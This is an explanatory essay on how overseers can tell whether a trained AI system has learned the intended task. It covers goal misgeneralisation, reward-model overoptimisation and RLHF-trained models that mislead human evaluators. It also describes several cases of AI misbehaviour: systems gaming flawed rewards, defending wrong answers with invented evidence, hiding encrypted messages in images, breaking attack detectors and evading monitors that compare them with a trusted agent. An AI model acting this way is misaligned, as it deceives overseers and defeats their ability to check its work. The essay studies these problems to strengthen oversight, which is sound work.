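One line of the routing system's code scores each route in kilometres, so a dispatcher who reads that line knows what the system minimises. Suppose the company replaces the system with a neural network. The network proposes routes for many past days, a person marks each route right or wrong, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters (millions of numbers) until the person marks nearly all the routes right. The dispatcher can read the marks and the training program, but she can't tell from any of the parameters whether the network minimises distance or waiting time.

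In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish the objective designers want, the score they train the system on, and the objective that best describes what the system then does. The score is misspecified if it doesn't match what the designers want. Even if the score is exactly right, the system can still behave as if it were pursuing a different objective, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

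### Correct feedback that fits two tasks

Suppose every training day had ten customers in the west and one in the east, so that the shortest route always gave the shortest waits too. A company's choice of score on such a day would give no evidence of which of the two it wanted, and neither would a person's marks. Even a person who cared only about waits and marked every route correctly would give full marks to a network that minimises distance, so a million such days wouldn't change the odds between the two tasks. Keeping some days back for a final test doesn't help if those days are like the others. The shop manager's 59 random checks were enough only because the two readings differed on 5% of her lists, and here they never differ.

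Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two objectives have the same optimal behaviour in every training condition. Which objective the network learns then depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of its design and training method to favour some solutions over others. The network is likely to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy is simpler to learn or if progress on it comes more often.

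### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. A character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

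An overseer who only counted coins could have missed this. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the altered ones, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it, which can look like partial success. The small difference between the two agents may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

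The agent's behaviour also fitted more than one wrong goal, such as moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, as an agent that had learned to move right would. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An overseer who relied on those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

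In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was offered a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training feedback had been correct whether the task was to find yellow objects or to find lines.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun problem, but other games needed more such levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. They also prove that a few distinguishing cases may not be enough. Suppose each level's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, fails on a share α of the levels. An agent that pursues the proxy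 then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. Training that stops within ε of that best average can therefore end with this agent whenever α ≤ ε.

### Shields, bad guides and needless questions

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200, because their training included times without monsters.

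Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It received its negative rewards as an input throughout, so it had information that could have revealed the mistake.

The language model Gopher made a similar error without any reward training. Its prompt contained ten examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluating it. When given 6 + 2, the model output the question "What's 6?" before giving an answer. So a system can ask a clarifying question without having detected an ambiguity.

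Progress signals can also fail to show that a system has learned the wrong task. An agent that kept learning as it chopped trees earned more and more reward until shortly before its reward collapsed. It had cut down nearly all the trees, and it then earned almost nothing for a long time.

Shah and colleagues designed many of these examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't show how common it is. InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, may be a natural case, because it gave advice on shoplifting. But the people who rated its training answers may have preferred helpful replies to harmful questions, in which case the cause was misspecification. An overseer who saw only the advice could not tell which had happened.

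*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a biased idea of reward may do more harm as its predictions improve, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Language models that pass for the wrong reason

The coin experiment is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models bring associations from a vast amount of text to every new task.

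*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested how such associations affect a language-model agent in simple grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to unlock the door to its goal. But an object that looked like a goal and had no use in the task also influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that training had linked keys with progress in games. An overseer who recorded only whether the agent reached its goal could miss this influence.

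A system can pass a test because of a misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted a set of older safety tests into text. Each test has a visible reward and a hidden measure of whether the agent behaved safely. In the test of whether agents block attempts to interrupt them, models scored well on the hidden measure because they had misunderstood the environment. In several other tests, they earned high visible reward but failed the hidden measure. Further training on the visible reward didn't correct this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These failures are closer to misspecification, because the visible reward left out what the designers cared about.

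Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) can also change behaviour far outside those examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made language models misaligned much more broadly. Tests confined to that subject would not reveal the wider change. But some of these datasets teach bad behaviour, so they aren't clean examples of correct feedback leading to a wrong goal. The grid-world results also don't show a language model steadily pursuing one wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

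### Fifty classifiers with the same score

A good result on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but which the system hasn't seen, may not tell an overseer whether training has produced the right model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that many different models can pass such a test. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

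The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting parameters. They did the same with thirty copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on about 300 million images, but varied the seed and starting values only in the last stage of training. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, in percentage points.

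| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. More training data and a larger model raised accuracy but did not remove the differences between models.

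Ten models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training than on those from familiar cameras. Two of the models had confidence estimates that were about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

These models may differ only in how well they recognise bad images, so the results don't show that any of them learned another task. But as in CoinRun, the overseer can't tell from the held-out score which model she has.

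### Telling the candidates apart

Tests on shifted inputs, such as the new camera, can reveal differences that held-out tests miss. But the overseer has to guess which conditions will change, obtain examples and usually know the right outputs. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. It learned to book restaurants, and it keeps booking them once the pandemic starts and she wants video calls. An overseer who thought of a pandemic could test for this, but training data contains too many unvarying features for anyone to list.

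Some shifted tests require less knowledge from the overseer. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive tests, which change one detail of an input and compare the outputs. The dispatcher could keep the map fixed and change only how many customers live at each address. If the network's route never changes, the network is probably ignoring the number of customers. She doesn't need to know the best route to run this test, only that the number of customers should sometimes affect it.

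Comparing separately trained models requires even less judgement. The overseer needs the money to train several models and a way to compare their outputs, but she can find the cases where they disagree, and then examine them, without knowing the right answers in advance. This works only if the models have learned different things. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained from different random seeds behaved consistently, so comparing them would have revealed little. Disagreement can also be too common to be useful. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings, so an overseer who had to settle every disagreement would have to judge about half the images herself.

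An overseer can also use distinguishing cases to test trained agents, as the permeable wall showed, if she can think of the candidate goals and create the input. If she can't think of the candidates, a program may be able to search for the inputs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an "adversary" that searches for levels with high regret, the shortfall between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. A level where the mouse runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the adversary supplies more levels like it, and training on them corrects the mouse.

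In theory, this method prevents goal misgeneralisation on every kind of level the adversary can produce. In the experiments, the strongest version was robust in all three games even when as few as one in 100,000 of the original training levels could expose the proxy. But that version was given the best possible reward for every level. A version that used estimates instead did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. The method also needs reliable rewards on the levels the adversary finds. A weaker overseer may be unable to provide either. The dispatcher can't work out the best possible mean wait for twenty stops, and she may be least able to judge the unusual cases that the adversary finds.

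### Students better than their teachers

A system can also go beyond its feedback in the way its overseer intended. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model as a stand-in for a weaker human overseer.

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
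3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would fit its training labels perfectly but have a PGR of zero.

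The students almost always beat their teachers. Across 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when it was very wide, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like training a model on human judgement.

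Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already knows much of what it needs from earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. They added a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was widest, but made results slightly worse when the gap was small. Without the term, students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. Stopping training at the best moment would also have helped, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

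Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The student has little experience imitating small models, whereas a future system may be very good at predicting what a human would say. The student's earlier training also included a lot of human writing about tasks like these, and it may be harder to draw out knowledge that no human has written down.

Only someone who has the correct answers can use the PGR to measure success. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. One student disagrees with her on 200 questions and is right on 150 of them, so it gets 800 right. Another also disagrees on 200 but is right on only 50, so it gets 600 right. The teacher sees 80% agreement in both cases, and she can't tell which disagreements are her own mistakes because she gave the answers she thought were right. If she rejected every disagreement,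 the better student's score would fall to 700, the same as hers.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numerical values outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This guarantee would be useful because a teacher can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But the teacher would need some other reason to believe the assumptions, since a bad student may disagree just as much. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality limits the student's performance, and that training too long on weak labels makes the student copy their errors.

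### What a finite test can't rule out

If a set of tests leaves out some possible input, then for any system there could be another that gives the same outputs on every test but a different output on an untested input. A verifier who sees only the test outputs can't tell the two apart, so she has to give them the same verdict. This is true of a stronger overseer as well as a weaker one.

The argument shows that such a system could exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. If the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will face, passing them also limits how often it is likely to fail on such cases, as with the shop manager's 59 checks. An overseer who can check each output when it appears doesn't have to predict future behaviour. Freivalds' check, for example, catches a wrong table just as reliably when the system has never made a mistake before.

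*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a universal checker for safe behaviour, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, especially one written to be easy to verify.

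Friedl and colleagues prove a similar limit for training. In their example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using feedback from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. An agent that reports its own best judgement and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would both get full marks, but they would give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. If training selects agents only by their behaviour and does not favour any among equally capable ones, it may produce the agent that predicts the engineer.

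The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training makes some solutions more likely than others, and in Burns and colleagues' experiments this bias partly favoured the truth over the teacher's mistakes. The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses evidence from inside the agent, where the two ways of answering may look different.

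## What changes when the system is trained on the overseer's own judgement?

In Friedl and colleagues' example, an agent could get full marks by predicting an engineer's verdicts. The engineer made no mistakes during training, but most overseers make some. When their verdicts are the training signal, an output they approve by mistake earns the same reward as one they approve correctly, so their mistakes become part of the specification.

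Developers train many language models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Further training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the same people check the finished system, they may not notice that it has misunderstood its task, because it has already been trained to produce outputs that they are predicted to rate highly.

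### Knowing what the system knows

Suppose a system A receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. An overseer B gives it the score *B*(*y*), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Write *U*(*y*) for how good the output really is by B's own standards. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, this works if B's score is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A. That means A can't use anything it knows to predict whether the score is too high or too low. In symbols, the averages given A's knowledge are equal for every output:

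$$E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)].$$

If the overseer B knows everything that the system A knows about an output *y*, the output with the highest expected score is also the best one. If A knows something about *y* that B doesn't, its expected score and its quality can differ, and A may score highest with outputs that B overrates.

Christiano described this in 2016 as the "informed oversight problem". Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a system that writes novels. Suppose the system rewords an old novel so that a text search finds no match. Anyone who compared the two books would see the plagiarism, but the overseer doesn't know which of a million books to compare with the new one. The system has that information because it did the copying. Because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, a system may be much less intelligent than the overseer and still do them undetected, which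 is why Christiano argued that a cleverer overseer isn't enough.

Arbital gives two cases in which intelligence helps even less. In one, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives B part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match A's part, so she can't tell whether that part can be completed. In the other, A produces pictures of cats and may hide encrypted messages in their finest details. Without the key, B can't distinguish a message from random noise, so she has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score.

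A comment on Arbital's page points out that A can justify its Sudoku answer by showing the full solution, which works like a certificate in NP, but no short proof shows that a picture contains no hidden message. A could reveal a message to prove that one exists. B therefore needs evidence against A's own output, which A has no incentive to supply. An opponent in a debate would have that incentive, but could supply the evidence only if it knew about the message.

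### Why not reject whatever she can't follow?

In a later online exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai asked why it matters whether an AI system can create original art. Christiano replied with the example of an overseer who wants a system to protect her from attack, and who rewards it when it looks as if nobody has attacked her. The system can earn this reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them.

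Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale she can't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Elsewhere he gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. An overseer who rejects all such proposals gives up performance, as Byrnes described, and less cautious developers will end up with more capable systems. If she accepts proposals because similar ones have turned out well, she is again rewarding whatever looks good to her.

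Dai also suggested that the overseer could judge each action as if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve a plan with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but she would make that kind of mistake without an AI system too. Christiano disagreed, because people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works. He allowed an exception for people who find a plan by luck or by running a very powerful search.

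Dai replied with an example of such a search. Someone with an imperfect attack detector tries many ways of protecting a network and keeps the one after which the detector reports no attacks, but that measure may have broken the detector. Nobody in this example intends to deceive anyone, which suggests that searching hard for approval is enough to cause the problem.

### One convincing answer in a thousand

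Suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 looks right to the overseer. A single wrong answer then gets past her 0.1% of the time. If a system searches through 1,000 independent wrong answers for one that looks right, it succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

An overseer who catches 99.9% of wrong answers chosen at random has about a 95% chance of missing at least one in 3,000. She is as careful as before, but the wrong answers she sees are no longer chosen at random. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so a thousand rewordings of one bad answer would give the system a much smaller chance of getting one past her.

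The damage from an overseer's mistakes also depends on how often the system finds right answers. Suppose she approves every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000, and the system keeps trying until she approves something. If one attempt in ten is right, about 0.9% of the answers she approves are wrong. If one attempt in 10,000 is right, about 91% are wrong. Her approval is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where she is most likely to want help.

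Training can have a similar effect without any explicit search. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, 90 of a kind she always notices and 10 of a kind she never notices. Her feedback teaches the system to avoid the noticeable kind until 1,000 outputs contain only nine of them. The system now makes 19 errors instead of 100, but she catches only 47% of them, down from 90%. If she still believes she catches 90%, she will find nine errors and conclude that she has missed one, when she has missed ten. Her feedback also doesn't stop the hidden errors from becoming more common, which may happen if making them is an easier way to win her approval than doing the task properly.

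### Optimising against an imitation of the judge

Researchers measured these effects in several experiments between 2022 and 2024. The models were far less capable than today's, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a system optimises a learned imitation of its judge. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and called its score the "gold" score.

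1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. A language model was the system under training. The researchers optimised its answers against one of the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-*n*", which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score.
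4. The gold model scored the results.

At first, optimising the smaller model's score also raised the gold score. After a certain point, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues described this with two formulas. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and wrote *d* for its square root. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, starting from zero, was then

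$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the first formula is for best-of-*n* and the second for reinforcement learning. The number *α* sets the early gains and *β* sets how quickly they turn into losses. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance.

The table shows the best-of-*n* formula with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, which are invented values.

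| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, ten answers give most of the possible benefit, and choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from ten. An overseer who saw only the smaller reward model's score would see steady improvement down the table. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

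Random errors in the smaller model's scores wouldn't normally produce such a fall. If its score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would still rise by half a point, on average, for each point the smaller model's score rose. The fall therefore requires something else, such as a kind of answer that the smaller model consistently overrates.

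Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit its reward model more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance. This counts against the idea that a larger system always exploits its judge more, although the larger model was only five times the size of the smaller one.

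*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

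### Cars that never join the motorway

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies how agents exploit a flawed reward as they become more capable. In one simulation, a neural network controls cars joining a motorway where the other cars behave like human drivers. The intended task is to keep commutes short, but the reward is average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slows the traffic. Larger networks stop their cars before the merge. The many cars already on the motorway then go faster, which raises the average speed, but the average commute gets longer because the stopped cars never arrive.

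Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards across traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Optimising five of them led to worse results on the intended task. With four of those five, results worsened abruptly once the network passed a certain size. An overseer who tested a series of small networks and extended the trend would have had little warning of the drop.

Checking that the reward usually agrees with the intended task wouldn't have given her much protection either. The two were positively correlated, even for trained agents, in every case Pan and colleagues examined except the motorway reward based on average speed. Not every flawed reward was harmful, though. Agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also earned more points in the game, because they flew past more checkpoints.

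Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad agents without using the intended measure. They gave a detector a "trusted" agent, a fairly small network whose results humans had found acceptable. At regular steps, the detector compared the unknown agent's probabilities for its possible actions with those of the trusted agent in the same situation. Some versions used the average of the differences, and others used their range. The table shows how often two of these versions gave a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

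| Flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: goals wrongly weighted | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed instead of commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: goals wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither version worked consistently well, and an overseer who doesn't know what is wrong can't tell which one to use. Each row is also based on only 10 to 23 agents. Still, to make this kind of comparison, she needs only a mediocre agent that she trusts, and she doesn't have to know the right action in any situation.

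The detector measures how much an agent's behaviour differs from the trusted agent's, not whether it is harmful. A more capable agent is useful because it does things the trusted agent wouldn't do, and these look suspicious too. Pan and colleagues also warn that an agent trained to satisfy such a detector may learn to evade it.

### Higher approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

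In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for this task, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge it and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

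Correctness hardly changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

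The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. After training, they gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human data to train a reward model, so they imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. Training on this reward led the model to make fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its code was also harder to read. When answering questions, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented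 evidence and subtle errors of reasoning.

The models weren't more intelligent than their evaluators. People without a time limit had produced the correct answers, so the evaluators were weaker mainly because they lacked time, and longer reviews might have restored some of their accuracy. The errors were also wrong answers to the question asked, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would fail to notice that a model had misunderstood the question.

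### Asking for a report

Christiano suggested training the system to accompany each output with a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. For a novel, the report could list the books it refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody knows what form these reports should take in general, because they have to be able to reveal offences that nobody has thought of.

Honest reports are also hard to reward. One version of the proposal adds a bonus to the overseer's score for an informative report. Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation can lower the overseer's score. Suppose an original novel scores 6 points, a copy scores 9 if the overseer doesn't notice and 0 if she does, and a full report adds 2 points. An original novel with a full report gets 8, a copy with a full report gets 2, and a copy with an empty report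 gets 9, so the system does best by copying and disclosing nothing.

Raising the bonus to 4 points fixes this example, because the original novel with its report would then get 10. But the system also chooses what there is to report. If the bonus grows with the amount of information disclosed, a novel assembled from forty books could earn more than an original one with nothing to disclose.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead proposes deterring forbidden actions with a penalty large enough to make up for the overseer's small chance of detecting them. The overseer draws at random from a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the action. For plagiarism, a hint could be the title of a book to compare with the novel. If the overseer draws one title out of 1,000, and undetected copying earns 3 extra points, a penalty of about 3,000 points removes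 the average gain from copying.

This scheme assumes that the set always contains a hint that works and that the system correctly understands the penalty. A system that learns by trial and error might not encounter the penalty for a long time. It could copy 1,000 novels and still have a 37% chance of never being caught, and each undetected copy would reinforce the copying.

### Better judges and separate checks

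Another option is to strengthen the overseer with more time, expert advice or AI assistants. Christiano wants the overseer to know every relevant fact that the system knows, though she doesn't need to understand everything about how it works. A model that fits a line to data, for instance, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though she couldn't have chosen its numbers by hand. A large network is harder to match because training may give it knowledge drawn from complicated patterns in a vast amount of data, and a hint or explanation may not be enough to pass that knowledge on to her.

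Stronger oversight also takes more work. If judging an output takes ten times as much computation as producing it, Christiano says the overseer has to judge fewer than a tenth of the outputs to keep the total computation manageable, and the system must be trained on only those judgements. Assistants may also need oversight, because an assistant trained on the overseer's approval can learn to give convincing advice instead of good advice, for the same reason that the original system can learn to give convincing answers.

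The overseer can also keep some checks out of training. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs using two simple tests per problem, but also had a full set averaging 34 tests per problem. The full set exposed programs that earned the reward without solving the problem. A separate check must differ enough from the training judgement to catch what that judgement misses.

Such a check also wears out with use. Suppose it misses 5% of bad systems, and a company keeps retraining until a version passes. If every version is bad and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 14 passes is

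$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

The company never used the check as a reward, but it has still selected for systems that pass it. To avoid this, the company has to limit how often it uses the check or prepare new checks.

No separate check covers questions that the overseer can't check at all. If a system has answered a thousand checkable questions correctly, it may be truthful in general or only where someone can check. This record fits both possibilities, just as the delivery routes fitted two tasks, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Christiano has suggested that the overseer could still rely on the system if general truthfulness was initially the more plausible explanation. But if she thought it only slightly more plausible, she would remain almost evenly divided about whether to trust the answers she can't check.

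### Optimising less

The overseer can also limit how hard the system optimises her judgement. A common way is to penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score a model reached at a given distance from its original behaviour, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

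Stopping early works best near the peak, which the overseer can't see in the score she is optimising. Their formulas could help her predict where it will be. She could have a small number of outputs judged very carefully at several early stages, then use those judgements to estimate *α* and *β*. She would still need some judgements better than the ones used in training, but far fewer of them.

Taylor and colleagues use "mild optimization" for designs that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. One such design, a quantilizer, generates ordinary answers and picks one at random from the 10% the overseer rates highest. This makes any kind of answer at most ten times as common among its picks as among the ordinary answers. If wrong answers that look right make up 0.1% of the ordinary answers, they make up at most 1% of its picks.

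The same limit applies to good answers. If one ordinary attempt in 10,000 is right, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth is right at most once in 1,000 attempts. Quantilizing is a sensible precaution when ordinary answers are fairly good, but it loses most of the benefit of searching when right answers are rare.

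## Can the overseer find a misunderstanding in the system's reasoning or internal states?

Optimising less protects the overseer from some of her own mistakes, but she learns nothing new about the system from it. She might learn more by examining how the system reached its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with a copy of a model can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Two systems that give the same output on every test may still differ in their reasoning or in these numbers.

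### Error and deceit

Checking a system for deceit means comparing what it asserts with what it represents as true. A system that has misunderstood its task passes this check, because it doesn't represent its answer as wrong. For example, if a routing system has misunderstood its task and tells a dispatcher that the westward route is best, even a perfect lie detector won't flag the answer.

The overseer has to find out which task the system represents. How she can do that depends on what the system has inferred about waiting times.

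| What the system represents | Is "this is the best route" a lie? | What could expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| She wants short waits, and this route has long ones | Yes | Detecting the lie |
| The waits, but not that she cares about them | No | Asking for the mean wait |
| Only the distances | No | Finding that it ranks routes by kilometres |

A system that also sends customers their arrival times, for example, might calculate how long they wait without treating those waits as important. If the system represents only distances, an inspector will find no information about waits in it. The dispatcher then has to work out the waits herself or recognise that the system is minimising the wrong quantity.

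### Thoughts the AI doesn't think

John Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) applies this point to catastrophic risks. An AI might harm people as a side effect of a large project without considering them. An overseer who could read all its thoughts would find no plan to harm anyone. She would have to predict the harm herself from the AI's plan for the project, which may be too complicated for her to follow.

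Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, replied that people will be watching for an AI that is gaining power. The most obvious reason they would miss one is that it is trying to stop them from noticing, which requires it to think about what they will notice. He also suggested regularly asking the AI whether people would be happy with the results of its plans. He expects a dangerous AI to be able to answer correctly before it is powerful enough to do great harm, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

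Wentworth doubts that a model's answers to questions about its plans would tell the overseer much. A model trained to continue text may simply produce the words that usually follow such a question, without drawing on anything it has learned about its own plans. An inspector could then correctly report that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and her boss might wrongly conclude that its answer is true. Asking whether people will be happy also leaves out effects they would dislike but never notice. The overseer could ask the AI which questions to ask, but she couldn't tell whether its list left out something important.

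Wentworth thinks this can happen even with a modest gap in ability. He imagines a political dispute in which a capable campaigner finds and persuades the one or two officials who matter, while less able opponents hold a protest that those officials never see. The campaigner doesn't need to deceive the protesters, or even think about them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that an AI running on machines its overseers can switch off has to avoid many easy plans that would expose it, such as asking people for more resources. He argued that the AI must have learned to avoid these plans, and that overseers might notice this during training.

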